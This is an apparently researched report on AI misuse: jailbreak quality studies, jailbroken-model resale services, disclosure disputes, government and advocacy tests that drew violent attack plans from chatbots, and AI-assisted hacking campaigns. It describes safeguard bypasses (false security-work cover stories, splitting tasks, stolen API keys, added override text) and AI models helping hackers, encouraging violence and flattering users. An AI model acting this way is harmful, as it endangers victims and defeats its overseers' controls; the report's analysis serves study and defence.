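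However, nobody checked whether the instructions would work. A detailed, relevant answer could pass even if it was wrong, and an untrained user might not notice the mistake until the project failed. For the formula, the test gives a good idea of the chance per try but only a partial idea of *u*, the share of people who receive usable output. It doesn't measure how many of those people would act on it.

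Even when criminals bypass a model's safeguards, the results can be modest. In May 2026 the security company Trend Micro discovered a campaign whose operators had done this with a leading model. The model processed explicit requests to promote an investment scam and to produce variations on victims' passwords. The operators cracked the accounts of 29 website administrators, broke into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. The theft was serious for the wallet's owner, but Trend Micro concluded that AI had made the operation cheaper to run without guaranteeing success on a large scale.

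### How good the answers are after a bypass

Researchers noticed early on that many jailbreaks were empty, meaning the model stopped refusing but gave a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a way to score how specific and convincing answers were. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the results, many published attacks produced answers that nominally complied but were worse than the same model's answers to innocent requests.

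Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put a number on the loss. They used questions with known answers, such as maths problems, so that they could check the accuracy of a jailbroken model. The tax is

(A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly and A₁ is the share it answers correctly under the jailbreak. The worst attack had a tax of 91%. A model that normally solved 80 problems out of 100 would then solve about seven. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between this tax and how often an attack succeeded, so an attack might nearly always get an answer and nearly always a bad one. They also found that more capable models lost just as much.

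This last result has not held up on newer models. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost only 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the text, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, so they couldn't work on the question properly. The stronger models decoded the text and answered.

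Most of the 28 attacks would fail against Anthropic's current filters, but the strongest automated one got past them 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that attacks that were better at evading the filters did not damage the answers more. These results are easier to believe because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want them.

These results do not show that every jailbroken answer is now as good as an ordinary one. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and the researchers asked them in ten ways and kept the best score, as a skilled attacker might. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Jailbreaking may therefore barely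 affect a request for a fact but still greatly worsen a long piece of work. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right given how quickly the loss has shrunk.

### Buying access without the skill

People without the expertise to find a good jailbreak may be able to use someone else's for a small payment in cryptocurrency. This trade dates back to at least February 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool that a seller posted on the forum BreachForums that month, which was Grok with added instructions to get round its safeguards.

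By August 2026 anyone could find a similar service through Google. Kriminal.ai has a free tier and subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month, and its operators advertise their own uncensored AI. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the code the site sends to visitors' browsers contains a list of suppliers, with Grok as the main model. Kriminal adds text to each request telling the model to ignore its restrictions, so customers don't have to know anything about jailbreaks.

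The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked what it ran on. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd treats the link to Grok as confirmed by two methods and the link to Claude as weaker because it appears only in the code. The code lists versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot claimed to be Grok 4. The code is better evidence of the version because chatbots are often wrong about their own.

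The amount of harm Kriminal has done is unknown. According to its site, it has more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified these figures. If they are accurate, that is about eight messages per user, which does not suggest heavy use. ThreatDown established where the service gets its answers but did not trace them to any victims. It also argues that Kriminal would be hard to shut down because the hosting company, the payment processor and the model providers each see only part of the business. However, the service relies mostly on one supplier, SpaceXAI, which could at least interrupt it by closing the account.

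Sellers have also used better-guarded models. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

Other sellers avoid the big companies altogether. In August 2026, someone on the hacking forum Exploit advertised Luciferus, an uncensored service, for $35 to $75 a month. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes an investigation of the service by the security company Sophos. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model, but Sophos believes, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. When the researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, the cheapest tier produced source code, which they did not run. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes the lack of guardrails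 as lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime. Customers of this kind of service also don't depend on a jailbreak that an outside company could patch. *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes a similar service advertised as providing ransomware and phishing kits.

### How far substitutes cancel the benefit of a guarded model

Suppose a well-guarded model refuses a group of people who would otherwise have used it to do harm. Let *w* be the share of them who turn to a substitute, and *q* the harm they can do with it as a fraction of what they could have done with the guarded model. The share of harm that the refusal prevents is

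1 − w × q

Suppose 80% of the people who are refused switch to a substitute. If the substitute is 90% as useful, the refusal prevents only 28% of the harm. If the task is so difficult that the substitute is only 10% as useful, the refusal prevents 92%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the share of harm prevented differs between kinds of misuse.

For simple malware or a fraudulent email, *q* is probably close to 1. Open-weight models are also useful for some more specialised work. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of its harmful test requests and to produce the sample answers behind its grading rubrics. This suggests the model could supply the kind of detail the testers wanted, though they did not establish that all of it was correct.

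But criminals' choices suggest that substitutes have often been worse. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* found that a shortage of computing resources limited uncensored models and that many of their sellers were scammers. Many criminals therefore chose to jailbreak mainstream models. Trim would have little reason to build on Claude if a free open-weight model did everything Claude could do. This argument weakens as open-weight models improve, and it doesn't apply to people who would have switched to another mainstream chatbot.

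Those people are the harder problem for a careful company. An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can turn to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also flagship products and which FAR.AI broke cheaply, rather than settle for a small model on a home computer. The effect of Anthropic's safeguards therefore depends partly on its competitors. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all developers, based on defenses that some already use. It would make it harder for attackers to get help by switching between hosted models, but it would do nothing about Luciferus.

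### The dispute over disclosing jailbreaks

Companies can usually fix jailbreaks they know about. Outside researchers find many of them, and they disagree with the companies about whom they may tell. This dispute became much more prominent in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its newest models over a reported jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive of June 12 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Fable 5, but the order was narrower than that. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes the controls to the Department of Commerce.

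Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be about a way of jailbreaking Fable 5. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the matter down, but the government's later decision supports its account. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing.

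Access began to return on July 1, almost three weeks after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. If officials had first compared Fable 5 with other models, they might not have issued the order.

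Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may warn other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The rules for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are much stricter. A researcher has to be accepted into a paid programme and sign an agreement not to disclose any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI has a similar programme for jailbreaks involving these weapons.

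Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure after the suspension, not from the severity of the risk. There is also a reasonable case for more secrecy in biology. Software makers can patch a flaw once they hear of it, but there may be no quick defense against a new pathogen, and a jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. That is also a reason to warn the other company, but the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may do so.

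At other companies, a researcher may have nobody to tell about a jailbreak. Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because it thinks they take long-term work to fix. It relies instead on in-product feedback buttons that have no place to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because acknowledging a report creates a record that a victim could later use against the company. Neither is a neutral observer, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their account of the companies' motives is therefore less certain than their account of the rules, which they quote.

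They want agreements that let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive, grade and pass on reports. Without a legitimate way to report their findings and be paid, some researchers may sell them to people like the operators of Kriminal, a danger Anthropic has acknowledged.

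The clearinghouse is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In 2025 the center notified several AI companies about a pair of jailbreaks, and some changed their services to block them, according to a notice by Cullen. DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the supposedly leaked instructions in the report, and classed the problem as an ordinary jailbreak.

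## Advice for violent attacks and weapons

Most tests of jailbreaks end once the model has given a detailed answer, without checking whether the answer would be useful. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got plans for terrorist attacks from four chatbots, then visited proposed targets and consulted a bomb squad commander to assess the plans.

### Attack plans from the four most used chatbots

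GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario in which a homemade bomb causes mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid that causes economic harm. It labelled the platforms A to D without identifying them, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies. The investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

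The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they started with ready-made prompts from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE. These prompts failed on all four platforms, so every company would have passed a test that used only known prompts. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the chatbot's previous answers and using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They had intended to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but they got a plan from each one in under 12.

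Both bomb plans named a building in a major US city and an exact date and time that coincided with public events. The grid plans named particular substations and a type of weapon to use against them.

To check the plans, GAO consulted the bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Investigators also visited suggested locations and confirmed that they could find suggested materials. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. Some details were wrong. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged all four plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, not that the attacks would succeed.

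This is much better evidence of usable output than an automated grader's score, although a plan that looks sound to an expert can still fail in practice. It is weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. If attempts had the same chance of success on every platform, four successes out of four would be consistent with a success rate as low as about 40%, at the 95% confidence level.

The tests also don't show how much the chatbots added. GAO writes on the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new". The chatbots combined it into a plan within hours, rather than weeks or months. GAO did not have a second team plan the same attacks with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. Even if the estimate is too high, saving time could matter a lot for this kind of crime, because weeks of research give a person more chances to lose interest, make a mistake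 or tell someone who calls the police.

### How the companies replied

All four platforms tested refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but none of this stopped the investigators. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, when a real attacker would already have had the plan, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

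OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Responses with so few violations could still help someone plan an attack. The three bad answers may have contained the dangerous part, in which case OpenAI needs to stop a few more answers. Or, as Brinsa suggests, nearly every answer may have been acceptable by itself while the conversation as a whole still added up to a plan. To prevent that, OpenAI needs to judge whole conversations, which is harder.

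Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the tests.

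Google's point is fair, since GAO finished testing months before it published. But newer models are not necessarily safer, and only repeating the tests on these models would show whether they are. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, plans hearings on AI risks after becoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027.

### Help without a jailbreak

A few months before GAO's tests, other testers got help with violence simply by asking, without the effort GAO's investigators needed to get their plans. *Killer Apps*, a study that the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate published with CNN in March 2026, tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025.

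The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Their 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that they planted clues to the purpose of their questions, such as racist remarks and the slang of misogynist "incel" forums. Because they didn't disguise that purpose, any chatbot that helped them was complying with the request, not being tricked.

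Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports a total of 720 chatbot responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% of responses contained what the researchers called "actionable assistance" and 12% discouraged the user from violence.

The chatbots differed widely in how often they helped. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses. The other nine chatbots did so in only about 5% of theirs on average, assuming each chatbot gave the same number of responses. These results show that a company can build a popular chatbot that does better than most of those tested.

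The 75% figure is harder to interpret. ChatGPT gave a user who was interested in school violence maps of a high school campus. Character.AI supplied the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was "planning a little raid". Anyone can find a party's headquarters with a search engine, so this kind of answer adds very little to what an attacker can do. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The findings also come from scripted conversations, so they don't measure how many real would-be attackers get help.

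In the study, however, DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases. A search engine may return the same information, but without the encouragement. For a boy who is unsure whether to carry out an attack, the encouragement may well matter more than the information.

Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. OpenAI and Google objected that they had introduced new models since the study. GAO later tested ChatGPT and Gemini, in April 2026, and its ready-made prompts failed. But GAO used different prompts and a different standard of success, so its results don't show how the newer models would respond to the supposed 13-year-olds.

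Claude did best with the teenagers in *Killer Apps*, but it was also one of the four platforms from which GAO got a viable plan. These results are compatible because *Killer Apps* tested how chatbots respond to someone who makes no effort to hide a violent purpose, while GAO tested what a patient adult can eventually get out of them. Good default behaviour protects people from impulsive and careless attackers, who may be the majority, but it offers much less protection from someone prepared to spend a day lying to a chatbot.

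### What chatbots contributed to real attacks

In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Logs from the investigation showed that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to Security Management. Investigators can't show this much in most cases of suspected misuse, but the logs don't establish that he needed the chatbot. GAO found that even the much more detailed plans in its tests contained no new information, so he could probably have found similar guidance elsewhere with more effort.

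In Finland that May, a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates at school after spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. A search engine is a poor substitute for this kind of help because it can't comment on a draft or suggest improvements to a plan. But people wrote manifestos and stabbed classmates before chatbots existed. The months of conversation could have strengthened the boy's resolve or simply reflected resolve he already had.

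Less public evidence is available about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to an article on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee, the suspect had allegedly talked to ChatGPT about plans to attack the campus, and Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI as a result. The allegation covers only what the suspect discussed, not what ChatGPT replied, whether it refused at first, or whether anything it wrote changed the attack.

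The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 has raised more questions about OpenAI's own decisions than any other case. The family of a critically wounded child is suing the company, claiming that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance". They also claim that ChatGPT acted as a counsellor and trusted confidant, and that OpenAI designed it to mirror and affirm users' emotions. If these claims are true, both sycophancy and the information ChatGPT provided contributed to the attack. No court has yet tested the family's allegations against the full conversations.

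In this case, the attacker got round a safeguard without jailbreaking the model. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for breaking its rules, but the attacker opened a second one. Better refusal training would not have enforced the ban, because OpenAI needed to recognise that the new account belonged to the same person.

None of these accounts describes a jailbreak. Some attackers may have used one that went unreported, but the *Killer Apps* results suggest that they often wouldn't have needed one. Three-quarters of the test responses gave some help to a user who had all but stated a violent purpose.

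To find out how much a chatbot contributed to an attack, investigators would have to compare the dates of the conversation with the dates of the preparations. If the attacker chose the target and obtained the weapon before mentioning either to the chatbot, its practical contribution was probably small. If the chatbot corrected a serious mistake in the plan, its contribution was large, because the attack might have failed without the correction. For now, investigators can at best trace harm to a chatbot in these cases, and they are far from measuring its effect.

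### Missiles and pathogens

Companies sometimes detect weapons projects before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven kinds of harm, including conventional weapons and biological misuse. In one case, users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model, ABC News reports. No victim was identified.

The failure is not very reassuring. Building a missile requires materials, equipment and repeated testing as well as advice, and a group that lacks one of these may obtain it later. The advice may still have been useful. A group can learn a good deal from an unsuccessful attempt, and a better model might correct the mistake next time. The users in these cases had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Anthropic's most capable ones.

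The main worry with biological weapons is that a model could replace expertise that few people have. Unlike a car bomb, a contagious pathogen can also spread far beyond the site of the attack. This helps explain why the UK's AI Security Institute found one model's safeguards much harder to break for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm. Refusing to help with a biological weapon may also prevent more harm than refusing to write a fraudulent email, because a weaker model may be a poor substitute in such difficult work.

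It is still very uncertain how much a chatbot would help a beginner make a biological weapon. The early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited tested models that are now obsolete and measured only access to information, and a beginner with perfect instructions may still fail at the laboratory work. A more convincing experiment would give beginners harmless laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty, let a randomly chosen half of the beginners use a current model, and compare what each group produced.

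Even that experiment could underestimate how useful the model is to an attacker, because volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. It could also overestimate this, because volunteers may have a working laboratory and staff to keep them safe, which an attacker would not have.

### Why the worst outcomes leave so few records

In the formula for extra harm, the number of people who act is large for fraud, and the loss for each victim is usually modest. By contrast, hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about explosives or pathogens intends to kill people, and few of those who do will complete an attack, but a single successful attack could have thousands of victims.

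A pathway like this can be very dangerous for years without any deaths being traced to it. For example, if AI models created a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people and would not have happened otherwise, they would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Yet the chance of seeing no such attack in ten years would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and someone who looked only at the record would probably conclude that there was no danger.

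By the same arithmetic, the record can't prove that the risk is as high as 1%. If the true figure were 0.01%, the first ten years would most likely look identical. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to study the earlier steps, such as how many people try, whether they get usable help and where they get stuck. GAO's tests help with one of those steps, but they can't show how many people with a viable plan would carry it out.

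Smaller attacks are easier to count, but their records are often incomplete too. The attacker may be dead or unwilling to talk, and the company that holds the conversations may disclose them only during an investigation or a lawsuit. If police arrest someone before an attack, there may be plenty of records, but no one can know whether the attack would have happened.

### When a company tells the police

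Refusing to help a person plan an attack or closing their account doesn't stop them from planning it in some other way. When a conversation suggests that someone is about to be killed, the AI company may be the only other party that knows, and it has to decide whether to call the police.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account after its staff flagged it for use linked to potential violence, but the company did not alert the police. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, later said the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" for doing so. The family claims that OpenAI had specific knowledge of long-range planning. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a person can plan an attack in detail without intending to carry it out soon. A rule that requires an attack to be imminent will tend to miss people who plan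 months ahead.

OpenAI made a different decision a few months after the shooting and reported a user to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. The user, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, had begun confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 about a breakup. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend and then kill himself. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County.

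By then he was also threatening the woman's family. An officer who read the messages concluded that they showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. When police went to check on the woman, who was 21, they learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. She had saved many of his messages, including threats. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation and no prison time.

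The Florida messages seem to fit OpenAI's threshold unusually well. They identified a victim, and the man had written that he would kill her before the end of the month. Police could visit her, and her own records supported the report. The report brought police to a woman who was being stalked and had been too frightened to break up with the man in person, though nobody can prove that it saved her life.

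This case is evidence in favor of reporting, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT gave harmful help, because the file that reached the sheriff's office left out ChatGPT's replies to the man. ChatGPT might have encouraged him, tried to calm him down or refused to discuss the subject, and each would imply something different about its safeguards.

If companies reported more users to the police, they would risk reporting many harmless people, because true cases are so rare. If 100 of a company's 100 million users were planning an attack, and its software detected 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the others, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the 90. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous, and police could not investigate them all properly. Many would be novelists, or people describing violent thoughts that they would never act on. Some people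 with such thoughts might stop seeking help if they expected a visit from the police.

That is a strong argument against sending every automatic alert to the police, but a much weaker defense of what happened before Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has a team that can review worrying conversations, and its staff had already flagged this user and considered the violations serious enough for a ban. Presumably, far fewer people reach that stage than are flagged by software. In those cases, a company could ask a threat specialist for a second opinion, or use a lower threshold for reporting than "imminent".

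Banning a potentially dangerous person without reporting them can also leave the company unable to monitor them, while no one else is made aware of the danger. After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who try to evade its safeguards, and would prioritise finding the highest-risk offenders. The Florida report may reflect that promise, but a single case isn't enough to establish that the company now catches more of these people. According to IT之家, OpenAI still rarely makes reports to the police on its own initiative.

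Reporting also depends on the company having access to the conversation. If the man in Florida had typed the same messages into an open-weight model on his own computer, OpenAI would have had nothing to send to the FBI.

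## Hacking, extortion and state surveillance

Hacking leaves better records than most plans for violence because the attacker has to keep scripts and stolen files on a computer somewhere. If that computer is badly protected, investigators may also find the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. That is how outsiders read the chatbot requests behind a series of thefts from Mexican government agencies in the winter of 2025–26.

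### One break-in from the first request to the loss

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes how an unknown hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, asked it to play an elite hacker and claimed to be working for a bug bounty, which many organisations pay to outsiders who report flaws in their systems. Claude had no way to check whether Mexico's tax authority had agreed to this. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the conversations on the open internet while testing new ways to observe hackers.

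When the hacker added rules about deleting logs and command history, Claude objected, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude complied. The objection was good, and nothing in Gambit's account suggests that the playbook addressed it.

Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks. It still refused occasionally, according to Anthropic, but the hacker could keep trying. Gambit found evidence that the hacker exploited at least 20 flaws.

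When Claude got stuck, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks and on the chance of being caught, while OpenAI says its models refused the requests that broke its rules. Both may be partly right, because some requests that help a hacker, such as summarising a table, don't look much like hacking. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes OpenAI's models as processing the collected data and writing it up in Spanish.

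Dragos examined over 350 files from the attack on the water utility in Monterrey. The hacker got into its office network in January and told Claude to explore. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the systems controlling the water supply, and singled it out as a valuable target, although the hacker had shown no interest in such systems or knowledge of them. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. The attempt failed because none of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker ever reached the controls.

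Anthropic banned the accounts too late to prevent the theft. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files and material related to 195 million taxpayer records. (Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure isn't a count of victims.) SOCRadar, a security company, also lists health information and details about victims of domestic violence. A leaked address could endanger those victims more than fraud would.

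VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives the final count from Gambit's full report, published in April. But the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute also dismissed the claim. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. The intrusion at the water utility is the best-supported part of the account because a second company checked it. The theft has been traced, but nobody has established what the hacker did with the stolen identities or whether citizens were later harmed.

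### How the attacks changed from August 2025 to September 2026

The Mexican hacker's methods closely resembled two earlier cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month. They included hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and kept this cover story in a file that Claude consulted throughout.

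Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted those records. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish them instead. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and victims had two or three days to pay. Anthropic does not report whether any victims paid.

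Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a program running many copies of Claude to try to break into roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

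Many security researchers did not believe this account, or thought it exaggerated. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports that Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can look for on their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

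Beaumont's complaint was the most serious, because without such traces nobody outside Anthropic could check the story. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes another sceptic, Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can, and asked why the models give attackers what they want "90% of the time". But Anthropic's figure was the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it granted. The Mexican conversations, which came from outside Anthropic, have since shown how a hacker can be refused and still get most of the work done.

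By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing server addresses and other indicators for many of its cases. The largest espionage case in that month's report involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the operator had targeted, including some that appeared only in plans or scans, so CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates the campaign slightly when it describes them all as hit.

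The confirmed losses were still large. The operator took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. A government technology authority in North Africa lost more than 300,000 national identity records. The operator also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi to infect the devices of guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same hotel attack in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its description supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily of Claude's part in it.

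Claude also helped the operator keep using malware after security products had begun to detect it. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to write new malware. In this case, AI agents checked whether security products had flagged the malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer flagged it. Anthropic concludes that attackers could, at least in theory, rewrite malware faster than defenders can respond.

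Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, worked on an even larger scale. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. At a technology company, the affiliates stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records, then posted the data on a public website to press for a ransom.

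The time from entry to theft is a better way to compare these breaches with the 2025 attacks than the number of victims. One compromised software provider exposed thousands of organisations, compared with 17 victims in 2025, but anyone who breaks into a supplier can reach its customers, and criminals did so long before they had AI. One of these breaches took only hours, and in another the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

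### False stories, divided tasks and stolen keys

The extortionist, the Chinese spies and the Mexican hacker all told Claude that they were doing legitimate security work. So did a suspected affiliate of the ransomware gang The Gentlemen, who used Claude Code in attacks on at least six organisations, according to Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs*. This lie is hard to defend against because real security testers make the same requests, and refusing them all would deprive defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic now sends some of this work through a programme that verifies who professionals are before they get help, which seems a better test than a cover story anyone can type.

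The Chinese spies also divided the work into small technical tasks. Their program gave Claude one task at a time, and each looked legitimate on its own.

In an Iranian case, an actor used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages, some of them disguised as tools for getting around internet censorship and shown only to visitors in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the project into ordinary-looking web-development jobs across smaller sessions.

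Someone who keeps asking may eventually get past a 90% refusal rate, but malware needs many parts, and one part alone might not work. The actor therefore probably gained more by dividing the project than by repeating the openly malicious requests.

Attackers can also use stolen API keys to get around account-level safeguards. An API key is a long password that lets a company's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. The thief still has to get Claude to cooperate, but the requests appear under the company's name and the company pays for them. Account monitoring may then show only that a customer's usage has gone up, and if Anthropic disables the key, the thief can switch to another stolen one.

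ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a purpose-built program to find, test and rotate them. Stolen keys are also bought and sold. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. In all the key thefts Anthropic describes, the keys came from its customers, not from Anthropic's own systems. Many customers had left their keys in apps or public code, so part of the remedy is for customers to protect AI keys as carefully as bank passwords.

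### What 832 banned accounts were doing

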